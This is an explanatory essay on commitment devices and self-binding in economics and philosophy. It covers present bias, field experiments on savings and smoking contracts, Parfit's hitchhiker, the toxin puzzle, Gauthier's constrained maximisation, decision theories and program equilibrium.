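A commitment can be worth making even if nobody else ever learns of it. People sometimes expect to want something later that they don't want now, and they may prefer to follow their present wishes. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to shipwreck. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz (1955) quoted these instructions at the head of *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* and asked when ordinary consumers would have reason to restrict their own later choices.

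### Plans that stop being best

Strotz imagines someone with a fixed stock of goods to consume over several years. They choose the plan they like best today but can revise it at any time, and nothing unexpected happens to their tastes or wealth. Whether they stick to the plan depends on how they discount, meaning how much less they value a pleasure the further off it is. If each extra year of delay reduces its value by the same proportion, they stick to the plan, because the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. Strotz proved that no other way of discounting by delay guarantees this. With any other, people will generally want to abandon their earlier plans, which economists call time inconsistency. Valuing champagne more on a birthday doesn't cause this, because the birthday stays on the same date. Shefrin (2025) also applies the term to people who plan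 which risks they would accept tomorrow and then change their minds as events unfold.

Suppose Ana can have a reward worth 10 tomorrow or one worth 15 the day after. She is present-biased, meaning she gives full weight to whatever happens now and 60% weight to anything later, regardless of the delay.

| | 10 tomorrow | 15 the day after |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Ana today | 6 | 9 |
| Value to Ana tomorrow | 10 | 9 |

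Today she prefers to wait for the larger reward, but tomorrow she will take the smaller one. If she can remove tomorrow's option, she gets a reward she now values at 9 instead of 6, so she should be willing to pay up to 3 today to do it. An immediate fine of more than 1 for taking the smaller reward would also make her wait. By contrast, if she discounted by 20% for each day of delay, the rewards would be worth 8 and 9.6 to her today and 10 and 12 tomorrow, so she would wait without either measure.

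Strotz describes two strategies for someone in Ana's position, precommitment and consistent planning. His examples of precommitment include Christmas savings clubs that pay little interest, and his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. Consistent planning means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. Suppose Ana must spend 1 today on preparations to have the option of the larger reward. If she can't bind herself to wait, she should save the 1, because she won't wait for the reward anyway.

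Self-binding isn't always prudent. Strotz notes that people who buy on credit, with no payment due for two months, also bind their later selves, often for the sake of a present pleasure. He would trust people to commit to how they divide their spending between future years if the commitment started a couple of years later, when no immediate pleasure is at stake. But he doubts that anyone can say which of a person's successive selves ought to prevail. Most later work judges a commitment from the standpoint of the self who plans ahead, without addressing this doubt.

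### Knowing one's own weakness

Ana will pay to bind herself only if she foresees the reversal. Economists call people who foresee it fully "sophisticated" and those who don't foresee it at all "naive". A naive Ana thinks that tomorrow she will value the later reward at its full 15, so she sees no need for a fine. If preparations cost 1, she will pay for them and then take the smaller reward.

Someone who is partly aware of their present bias may do worse still. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, modelled people who know they are present-biased but underestimate by how much. Suppose Ana thinks her weight on later rewards will be 65% when it will really be 60%. She expects to value the later reward at 9.75 tomorrow, just short of the 10 she could take immediately, and concludes that a fine of 0.3 will make her wait. The next day, waiting is worth only 9 to her, while the smaller reward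 is worth 9.7 even after the fine, so she takes it and pays. Without the commitment she would have had the full 10.

In John's model, any underestimate, however small, leads to this result because people choose the lightest penalty they think will work. They could choose a heavier one to allow a margin for error, but they would then lose more if an accident stopped them from keeping the commitment. For that reason, people who know they are severely present-biased may refuse to commit at all.

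### Other reasons to bind oneself

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) showed that someone whose preferences never reverse may still want fewer options, because resisting temptation is unpleasant. In their model, each option *x* has a value *u*(*x*) on reflection and a temptation value *v*(*x*). A person picks the option on the menu with the highest *u* + *v*, and resisting temptation lowers their utility by the difference between the highest *v* on the menu and the *v* of the option they picked.

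Suppose salad has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, while cake has *u* = 4 and *v* = 3. If both are on the menu, Ana picks salad because its *u* + *v* is higher (10 against 7), but resisting the cake lowers her utility by 3, so the dinner is worth 7 to her. A restaurant that serves only salad gives her 10. She would give up as much as 3 units of utility to go there, even though she would eat the same meal in either place. An observer who looked only at what she ate would see no reason for her to commit.

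Séverine Toussaert (2018) looked in the laboratory for people who resist temptation but find doing so unpleasant. Subjects could give up access to a tempting story while they did a tedious task. According to John's summary, 38% gave it up when this was free and 26% when it was costly, and Toussaert classed between 23% and 36% of subjects as people of this type.

A policy-maker whose goals stay the same may still need to bind itself, because its best plan can change once other people act on what they expect it to do. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott make this argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and one of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose that some families would gain 3 in total by building there, that floods would do 10 worth of damage, and that a dam would cost the government 6. If the families expect no dam, they build elsewhere. But once the houses are there, a government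 that wants the best result for everyone will spend 6 on a dam rather than let the families lose 10. The families foresee this and build, which leaves society 3 worse off than if nobody had built. To prevent this, the government has to commit in advance to not building the dam, and, as with promises and threats, the people it wants to influence have to be able to see the commitment.

The same argument applies to inflation. A government may announce low inflation and then, once people have relied on the announcement, let prices rise to reduce unemployment. If people expect this, inflation rises but unemployment doesn't fall. Economists often cite this as a reason to give control of interest rates to an independent central bank.

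In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster argued that people are imperfectly rational, in that they can make good plans but fail to keep to them through weakness of will. Ulysses (the Latin name for Odysseus) deals with this indirectly, by arranging beforehand that his weakness won't matter. Elster suggested that voters bind themselves in a similar way when they set up a central bank, give powers to judges or require a supermajority to amend the constitution.

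In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Jon Elster partly retracted his earlier view that societies use constitutions to bind themselves. People who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as future majorities, rather than themselves. This weakens the case for obeying the constraint, because a later majority, unlike Ulysses, may neither have asked to be bound nor benefited from it.

### Experiments with deadlines, savings and cigarettes

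In an experiment published in 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let students set their own binding deadlines for course essays, with a small grade penalty for lateness. A student with no self-control problem would choose the latest dates allowed, but about two-thirds chose earlier ones. In a second experiment, with paid proofreaders, people who set their own deadlines did better than those with a single final deadline but worse than those given evenly spaced deadlines.

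Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman (2018) got less encouraging results with deadlines that could not be made up once missed. With one task, 57% of those who could set a deadline finished on time, against 46% of a control group. With three tasks, the figures were 37% and 47%.

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a Philippine bank to offer 710 randomly chosen current and former clients an account that locked savings until a date or target amount that the client chose. After a year, the average savings of those offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than the control group's. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions suggested present bias were more likely to open the account.

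Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the Philippines an account into which they paid money for six months before taking a urine test. Those who failed lost their savings to charity. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. Since only 11% accepted, an effect of that size means that the contract raised their chance of passing by roughly 27 percentage points, if the offer made no difference to anyone else. (Giné and colleagues disclosed that Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online, and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.)

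John's experiment, also in the Philippines, tested a commitment to make regular deposits. The sample was 913 people, mostly on low incomes, and a random half got the offer. Clients chose their own savings plan and penalty, subject to a minimum. If they fell three instalments behind, the bank closed the account and gave the penalty to charity. By the clients' target dates, the offer had raised average bank savings by 429 pesos (about $10), compared with 148 pesos for a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had used.

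John also compiled take-up and completion rates from earlier studies, including one by Supreet Kaur and colleagues (2015) in which data-entry workers could choose a contract that cut their pay if they missed a target.

| Study | Commitment | Accepted | Succeeded, of those who accepted | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and Wertenbroch | Essay deadlines | 68% | 100% | 1% of the grade per day |
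| Ashraf and colleagues | Locked savings | 28% | 10% (clients with a target amount, within a year) | Savings stay locked |
| Giné and colleagues | Smoking deposit | 11% | 34% | Deposit |
| John | Regular deposits | 27% | 45% | Usually 150–300 pesos |
| Kaur and colleagues | Daily work target | 36% | 97% | Half the day's earnings |

These success rates aren't strictly comparable, and people may benefit from trying even if they fall short. But averages can hide a lot of failure. Half of the clients who opened an account in the study by Ashraf and colleagues never made a second deposit.

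For weight loss, the pooled evidence is limited. A 2019 review of three trials with 409 participants found that adding a commitment device to a weight-loss programme increased weight loss by about 1.5 kg in the short term. At twelve months, the estimated extra loss was 1.7 kg (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.4), based on two trials with 302 patients.

### Low take-up and frequent failure

John's results suggest that much of the failure occurred because people were only partly aware of their present bias. If everyone were present-biased and fully aware of it, and the future were predictable, far more people would accept commitments and almost nobody would fail. About 80% of clients chose the smallest penalty allowed. Of the 63 who defaulted, 35 stopped right after the opening deposit, whereas bad luck would have spread the defaults over the following months. People who showed present bias but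 reported little temptation were more likely to take the account and then default. Kaur's workers, by contrast, faced heavy penalties set by the experimenters and chose cautious targets. John had to infer self-awareness from a few survey questions about hypothetical restaurant vouchers, so the evidence for the role of partial awareness is only suggestive.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) presents a larger challenge. It counts 33 studies of the demand for commitment contracts and reports an experiment with 1,248 members of an American gym. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least a given number of times in the next four weeks. When the threshold was 8 visits, 64% chose the conditional payment, compared with 49% at 12 visits and 32% at 16. Members randomly assigned the 12-visit contract made 3.5 more visits on average, an apparent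 success for commitment.

But the experimenters also offered $80 on condition that members went *less* often than each threshold, and between 27% and 34% accepted. About half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. The two choices are hard to reconcile as one person's plan for self-control. Carrera and colleagues think many people misjudge what such contracts are worth to them, or like to say yes to offers. Members' choices were also largely unrelated to separate estimates of their present bias, and telling them that people at the gym tended to overestimate their future visits made them less willing to commit.

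Take-up is therefore a poor measure of whether people have, or know they have, a self-control problem. A present-biased person may turn down a commitment because they are unaware of the problem, or because they understand it well enough to expect to break it. Someone else may accept one by mistake. *How Robust is Commitment Demand?* (Suchy and Toussaert, 2024) proposed to test how stable these choices are by asking users of a food-ordering platform about the same meals twice, using three different methods.

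Carrera and colleagues estimated that gym members gave future benefits a weight of 55% but believed they would give them 84%. On these estimates, the contracts left the people who accepted them $8 to $19 worse off on average, depending on the attendance target. Some paid the penalty, and others put off going to the gym and then crammed in too many visits at the end. If the money members lost is counted as a benefit to other people, the contracts produce a small gain for society. Paying members for each visit, at a rate that raised attendance by the same amount, would have done much better. These figures rest on a model of one gym's members, but all-or-nothing targets seem likely to cause the same problem elsewhere.

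### When circumstances change

Strotz thought the main puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often. He answered that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will make sacrifices to keep options open as well as to close them.

Suppose Ana might have an emergency tomorrow, which would make the smaller reward worth 30 to her instead of 10. She can leave her options open, lock herself into waiting, or agree to a fine of 1.5 if she takes the smaller reward. The fine would make her wait on an ordinary day but not in an emergency. The table shows the average value of the reward, less any fine, before Ana applies her 60% weight.

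| Chance of emergency | No commitment | Lock | Fine of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 15 | 16.35 |
| 30% | 16 | 15 | 19.05 |

The lock is better than no commitment if the chance of an emergency is 10%, but worse if it is 30%. The fine is best in both cases because it still lets her take the smaller reward in an emergency. But this holds only if the fine is between 1 and 21. If it is lower, she will take the smaller reward every time and pay the fine as well, and if it is higher, it will stop her even in an emergency.

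Moderate uncertainty can make commitment unattractive. Carrera and colleagues consider a case in which the effort of a gym visit is equally likely to take any value within a range. If the effort exceeds the benefit at least 20% of the time, nobody who expects to give future benefits a weight of 80% or more should want any commitment, whether a penalty or a strict lock.

John cites a theoretical result by Manuel Amador and colleagues (2006) that the best contract for someone who values both commitment and flexibility sets a minimum amount to save in each period and leaves the rest to the person's choice. Loans with fixed instalments impose a similar discipline, and some people may borrow partly for that reason. Afzal, d'Adda and colleagues (2024), in *Demand for Commitment in Credit and Saving Contracts*, found substantial demand among microfinance clients in Pakistan for fixed repayment schedules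 in both loans and savings.

Another approach is to list the circumstances that release a person from the commitment. This works only if someone else can verify them, because a person who is merely tempted also has a reason to claim an emergency. The clients in John's study could close their accounts without penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a natural disaster or a move out of the bank's area. None used these exemptions during the six months of observation, although more than half defaulted.

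## Whether a rational agent can keep a plan without being bound

A fine, a lock or a delegate costs something, and someone else usually has to enforce it. Ben would need none of these if he could decide to hand over his pump once Ana's motor arrived, and then do it. But he would still gain by keeping the pump, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent who cares only about his own payoff could carry out that plan.

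### A ride, a toxin and a threat

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver would take him home for a large reward, which the man can pay only once they arrive. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can tell that he won't, and leaves him there. Parfit argues that the man can't save himself by deciding to pay, because nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do. This case, now known as Parfit's hitchhiker, has the same structure as the exchange of motor and pump if Ana moves first and can read Ben's mind.

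*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case in which nobody cares whether the agent does what they planned, whereas the driver at least wants the money. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by morning, hours before you are due to drink. You may then change your mind, but if you plan tonight to do so, you don't intend to drink. The contract forbids outside help, such as a hypnotist or a hitman who will kill you if you don't drink.

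Kavka thinks that you will fail to form the intention to drink the toxin, or at least find it extremely difficult. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink it, but you have no reason to actually drink it. He argues that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

Kavka's earlier paper, *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), raised the same problem for threats. It describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff. Retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka argues that forming the intention can be right, because it will probably prevent the attack without harming anyone, even though acting on it would be wrong. But rational and morally good leaders can't form the intention, because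 they recognise conclusive reasons not to retaliate. They might first have to corrupt themselves, for instance through a re-education programme that made them care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Leaders who were already that vengeful might even be wrong to reform.

Kavka is mainly concerned with morality, but self-interest can produce the same conflict. A small country may deter an invasion because it would resist even if resisting were suicidal.

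### From a useful disposition to a rational act

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier defends keeping one's side of such bargains. He contrasts two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what will be best for her from that point on. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those she expects to cooperate in return, as long as this leaves her better off than if nobody cooperated, and defects against everyone else.

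MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out Gauthier's argument as follows. Being a constrained maximiser benefits you because others of the same kind will cooperate with you, so it is rational to become one. If it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. It is therefore rational to keep your side of a bargain, even when you would gain by breaking it.

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) gives a more detailed defence by evaluating whole courses of action. Ben can't choose "sincerely assure Ana, then keep the pump" as a single plan, because if he plans to keep the pump, his assurance isn't sincere. He can either assure her and give, which is worth 3, or not assure her, which is worth 0. When the time comes to hand over the pump, Gauthier says he should ask whether keeping his word leaves him better off than if he had never given it. It does, so he should give.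 By the same test, you should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

Gauthier supports this with a comparison. Suppose the billionaire would accept, as proof of your intention, that you had spent the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. Most people would agree to this for a million dollars. Gauthier says it must then be rational just to decide to drink, which gets you the same money without the bad night. His opponent can agree that deciding to drink would be rational, if you could do it, but deny that drinking would be. Unlike the straps, a decision leaves you free to pour the toxin away in the morning.

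Threats fail Gauthier's test because if you have to carry one out, you end up worse off than if you had never made it. He acknowledged that this argument undercut his earlier defence of the rationality of nuclear deterrence.

But the test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose a farmer gets 5 by harvesting alone. If he and his neighbour help each other, he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0, or 6.4 on average. He would like to promise his help in return for hers. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so under the test he need not keep it. His neighbour would have to help first, and she needs a promise without exceptions. If he will help only when he is lucky, she can expect 8 from cooperating but 9 from working alone, so she refuses.

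Gauthier's solution is to judge whole policies, such as keeping every promise that was worth making given the risks. But a firm can also justify a policy of retaliating against rivals who cut their prices, even if a particular retaliation loses money. Whether Gauthier's account permits threats therefore depends on how broadly one describes the plan.

Edward McClennen offers a related defence in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Strotz's consistent planner adopts only plans they will later want to follow, whereas McClennen's "resolute" chooser adopts the best plan and follows it because they adopted it. In Ben's position, a consistent planner either misses the exchange or pays for a device to bind himself, while a resolute chooser gets the exchange without one. McClennen's argument is strongest when the later self also benefits from being resolute, as Ben's does, since he would otherwise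 never get the motor. It is weaker for the present-biased Ana, whose later self would rather take the smaller reward at once.

### How well others must read a cooperator

Being a constrained maximiser benefits someone only if other people can recognise that they are one. Gauthier called people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

We can work out how accurate these judgements must be in the exchange. Suppose Ana meets strangers, and in each meeting both people choose at the same time whether to give. A share *r* of the population are constrained maximisers, and each person judges the other's disposition correctly with probability *a*, independently of the other's judgement. Constrained maximisers give when they judge that the other is one too, and straightforward maximisers never give. Giving still lowers the giver's payoff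 by 2 and raises the receiver's by 5.

When two constrained maximisers meet, each gives with probability *a* and receives with probability *a*, so each can expect 3*a*. A constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one gives by mistake with probability 1 − *a* and expects −2(1 − *a*), while the other expects 5(1 − *a*). Two straightforward maximisers get nothing from each other. Being constrained is therefore better when

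3*ra* − 2(1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) > 5*r*(1 − *a*), or equivalently *a* > (3*r* + 2)/(6*r* + 2).

| Share of constrained maximisers | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 10% | 88% |

Wapner (2024), who analyses the toxin puzzle with an imperfect detector, reports estimates that current lie detectors correctly classify 70–80% of both true and false statements. That accuracy would be good enough in a population where slightly more than half are constrained maximisers, but not in one where only 10% are. Predicting what someone will do after they have got what they wanted may also be harder than detecting a lie.

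The hitchhiker needs much less accuracy from the driver because he has so much at stake. Suppose he values rescue at $1,000,000, the reward is $1,000, and the driver reads him correctly with probability *a*. If he is disposed to pay, he expects $999,000*a*, and if he isn't, he expects $1,000,000(1 − *a*). Being disposed to pay is better if the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* makes the general point that he has reason to care about his disposition even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces.

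The table treats the population as fixed, but the best disposition depends on how many others share it. If *a* is 75%, being constrained is best when most people are, but a constrained newcomer among straightforward maximisers would only lose by trusting her judgements. If she knew how rare constrained maximisers were, she would stop giving and do no better than anyone else. Choosing a disposition is therefore itself a stag hunt. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) adds to Gauthier's model the chance that constrained maximisers exploit each other by accident, and argues that the model justifies choosing constraint only for a single person entering a population of simple rule-followers, who aren't rational choosers themselves.

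An agent would do even better by seeming trustworthy and then breaking their word whenever it benefited them. Gauthier's argument works only if people are bad enough at this that they can expect to do better by being honest. That is plausible among close associates but less so among strangers who deal once.

### Rational irrationality

Parfit accepts that being trustworthy can benefit a person, but he denies that acting on that disposition is therefore rational. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe, and will probably kill the whole family even if he does. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats and torture no longer move him. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", because taking the drug is rational but what the man does under its influence is not.

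Gauthier replied that the man's crazy behaviour is rational too, because it convinces the robber. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, therefore changes the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, which achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, burning them would still be rational, because it results from a disposition that is good for the man.

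Another of Parfit's examples puts more pressure on Gauthier. Two people who can read each other's dispositions live on a desert island, and one keeps threatening to blow them both up in order to enslave the other. The victim protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. Should the victim refuse and die? Parfit considers three versions of Gauthier's principle:

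- It is rational to act on a disposition if you had good reason to acquire it. The victim did, so he should refuse. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion.
- You must also still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. This saves the victim in the original story. But if the disposition has already saved his life once, it has made his life go better, and he should still refuse, even if rescuers have just landed on the beach.
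- Having the disposition must be good for you now. The victim can hand over the coconut, but Ben can also keep the pump, because once he has the motor he would be better off without his trustworthiness.

Parfit's dilemma is hard to escape, because a principle strong enough to require Ben to keep his word also seems to require the victim to die rather than give up a coconut. Gauthier's 1994 test, which compares keeping a commitment with never having made one, has the same problem when the commitment has already brought large benefits.

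Gauthier also suggested that we may be unable to become trustworthy unless we believe that keeping our word is rational. Parfit answered that a belief can be useful without being true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone called Bertie who wore a pink bow tie could act rationally, the belief would still be false.

David Lewis took a position like Parfit's on nuclear deterrence. In *Devil's Bargains* (1984), he held that it might be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to act on it, although forming it could also be wrong for other reasons, such as the risk. Gauthier objected that anyone who accepts a policy must accept the acts it requires. According to Parfit, the policy requires only the intention, and the acts are unwelcome side effects that one can regret without regretting the policy.

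Michael Bratman's objection concerns when it makes sense to reopen a decision. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues that people with limited time and attention benefit from not constantly reconsidering their plans. This gives them a reason to stick to many intentions, but not to drink the toxin, because they can see in advance that drinking it will be pointless. In a 1999 essay, Bratman asked whether a person who sticks to a plan will later be glad that they did. Someone who resists a temptation usually will be, but someone who drinks the toxin will wish that they hadn't, and Ben won't regret having kept the pump. So on Bratman's account, Ana has a reason to wait for her larger reward without a lock, but Ben still needs a fine.

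Parfit and Gauthier both advise Ben to become trustworthy if he can, but they disagree about how he could do it. Gauthier thinks Ben can just decide to be trustworthy, because he will have good reason to keep his word. On Parfit's view, Ben must change his motives or beliefs, for example through habit or upbringing, and this change works as an internal commitment device.

### Whether wanting to bind oneself is a sign of a bad theory

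Decision theorists ask a similar question about rules for choosing. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act whose effects it expects to be best. Once it reaches town, an agent that follows this rule won't pay the driver who rescued it, since paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. A driver who foresees this leaves the agent in the desert. Evidential decision theory, which favours the act that would be the best news about the outcome, does no better here. The agent already knows it has been rescued, so paying would not be good news.

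Both agents would pay to bind themselves before meeting the driver. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne resist the kind of argument that faults a theory because its followers want protection from their own future use of it. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She likes apple, but if she eats infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden. Whatever she does with the others, eating one more piece never changes whether the total is finite or infinite. So she has reason to eat each one, and she loses Eden. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some large finite number. Arntzenius and his colleagues hold that her problem is her inability to bind herself, and that a decision rule isn't defective merely because it leads agents who can't bind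 themselves to disaster.

Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it. For example, it seems to excuse people whose preferences run in a circle. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little for each swap and end up with A again, but poorer. Many philosophers take this as evidence that such preferences are irrational. But someone with these preferences could also avoid the loss by binding herself in advance to refuse the swaps.

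Eating one more piece would improve any plan Eve makes to stop, so she has no best plan. This also weakens the analogy with the hitchhiker, who does have a best plan, which other people carry out without any device.

A defender of causal decision theory can say instead that the driver rewards irrationality. As Parfit points out, someone could reward any kind of irrationality, including bad reasoning about facts, and this wouldn't make it rational. But the driver would rescue anyone she expected to pay, whatever their reasons or decision theory. This makes the hitchhiker's loss harder to dismiss than a loss to a demon who punishes a particular theory, though it doesn't settle whether he should pay once he is home.

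### Choosing a policy in advance

An agent would never need to bind itself if it always acted as it would earlier have bound itself to act. This is roughly the idea behind updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on the forum LessWrong. The agent considers policies, each of which specifies an act for every situation it might face. It follows the policy that is best according to the beliefs it had before learning which situation it was in. Since a policy of paying gets the hitchhiker rescued, he pays even though he is already safe.

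Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the same verdict in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may also be at work elsewhere. If the driver predicts the hitchhiker by modelling how he decides, his choice in town and her prediction in the desert both depend on that function. He should therefore ask which output would be best in both places. (Programs that can read each other's code come close to meeting this assumption.)

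One difficulty is that a function has only one correct output for a given input. To compare options, the agent has to reason about what would follow if the function gave an output that it doesn't give, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no full account of how to do this. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes compute the same function, because the answer depends on how we interpret them. A driver who goes by facial expressions might not be computing anything like the hitchhiker's reasoning.

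Choosing by policy can also leave an agent worse off in particular cases. In the "counterfactual mugging", a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid it $100 on tails. On tails, it asks you for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed tails, you know that paying will get you nothing, but an updateless agent still pays.

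MacAskill gives his own counterexample to functional decision theory. You must take one of two boxes, and taking the right-hand one costs you $100. A predictor that errs only once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left-hand box if and only if it predicted that you would take the right-hand one. It has left you a note that it predicted you would take the right-hand box, so you know that the bomb is in the left-hand one. According to functional decision theory, you should still take the left-hand box and burn to death. This policy looks excellent in advance, because someone who follows it almost always saves $100 and almost never meets a bomb. MacAskill thinks it is plainly the wrong choice for someone who knows where the bomb is.

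This is much like the coconut case, and the disagreement is again about which moment matters. If you were choosing a disposition before the predictor examined you, you would choose to be someone who takes the left-hand box. A defender of the policy says that this settles the matter and that the note describes an extremely unlikely piece of bad luck. A critic replies that you are already reading the note and can save your life by paying $100.

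## Commitments conditional on what others commit to

When Ana and Ben choose at the same time, both have to bind themselves, and each would rather promise, "I will give if you will." This seems to protect both of them, but it is hard to say what such a promise requires.

### Promises that go in circles

Suppose Ana and Ben both bind themselves to do whatever the other does. They keep their promises if both give, but also if both withhold, so the promises don't determine whether the exchange happens. If Ana binds herself to match Ben while he binds himself to do the opposite of what she does, no outcome satisfies both promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. They can't both keep that promise, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

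Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, keep promises of this kind but add a rule for determining the outcome. If one outcome consistent with the promises is at least as good for every player as any other such outcome, the players get that outcome. Otherwise, everyone gets a payoff no better than the worst in the original game. When two players each promise to match the other, exchange and mutual withholding are both consistent with their promises, and the rule selects exchange because both players prefer it.

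Someone has to impose the bad payoff, though, and the rule works poorly in larger groups. With four or more players, any combination of acts, even a terrible one, can be an equilibrium. This is because the players can choose promises that prevent anyone from creating a new consistent outcome by changing only their own promise, so anyone who tries gets the bad payoff.

### Devices that respond to devices

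Kalai and colleagues avoid the circularity by making each commitment respond to the other side's commitment rather than to the resulting act. They start with a fixed set of commitment devices and a table of what each device does against every other, so any pair of devices has exactly one result. In the shop example, each shop could promise to undercut the price printed in the other's advertisement, whatever the other actually charges. Both would then sell at $450.

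One of their examples, about divorce lawyers who know each other's types, also applies to the exchange. Suppose Ana and Ben can each hire a conditional agent, who hands over the part if the other side has also hired a conditional agent and withholds it otherwise. They can also hire no one and either give or withhold, and an agent can't tell which an uncommitted person will do.

| | Ben hires an agent | Ben gives | Ben withholds |
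|---|---|---|---|
| Ana hires an agent | 3, 3 | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Ana gives | −2, 5 | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| Ana withholds | 0, 0 | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Hiring an agent is at least as good for Ana as her other options whatever Ben does, and strictly better if he hires one too. The same is true for Ben, so both hiring agents is an equilibrium, and the exchange goes through. Both withholding is also an equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to hire an agent.

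Kalai and colleagues call a set of devices voluntary if players can still play the original game without committing, and if no device can respond to what an uncommitted player chooses. Because of the second condition, the agent in the table withholds the part even from someone who would have given freely.

### Why almost any deal can be an equilibrium

In their main theorem, Kalai and colleagues prove that every finite two-player game has a single voluntary set of devices whose equilibria can produce every feasible pair of payoffs in which each player gets at least the amount the other cannot push them below. A pair is feasible if some lottery over the cells of the payoff table yields it on average. In the exchange, neither player can push the other below 0. Game theorists use the name "folk theorem" for results like this, in which a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria.

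To see how the proof works, suppose Ana and Ben want an arrangement in which they both give half the time and only Ben gives the other half. Ana would average 4 and Ben 0.5. Each submits a plan, a fallback act, and a number between 0 and 1. If their plans match, the devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 become 0.3. Both give if the result is below 0.5, and only Ben gives otherwise. If one player picks their number at random, with all values equally likely, every result is equally likely whatever the other picks, so the other cannot rig the lottery.

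If the plans don't match, the players carry out their fallback acts, and both have chosen to withhold. Ben therefore gets at most 0 by submitting a different plan, which is worse than his average of 0.5. (In some games a punishment works only if its target can't predict it. Players then choose their fallback acts at random, and no device can respond to them.)

### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) uses computer programs as commitment devices. Each player submits a program that reads the other program's code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

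In the exchange, both players could submit a program that gives if the other program's code is identical to its own and withholds otherwise. Each would get 3, and a player who switched to different code would get at most 0. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had both described this program in the 1980s.

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for programs, but it covers only payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently. This can exclude payoffs that are better for both players. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, they get nothing. With the joint lottery of Kalai and colleagues, chance can decide which player fights, and they average 5 each. If they randomise independently and with the same probabilities, they can average no more than 3.125 each.

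Exact matching is also fragile. If Ben's programmer adds a comment to the code, the programs no longer match and both withhold. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, which gives if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will give to it. If these axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot. It's less obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet, since each searches for a proof about a program that is itself searching for a proof.

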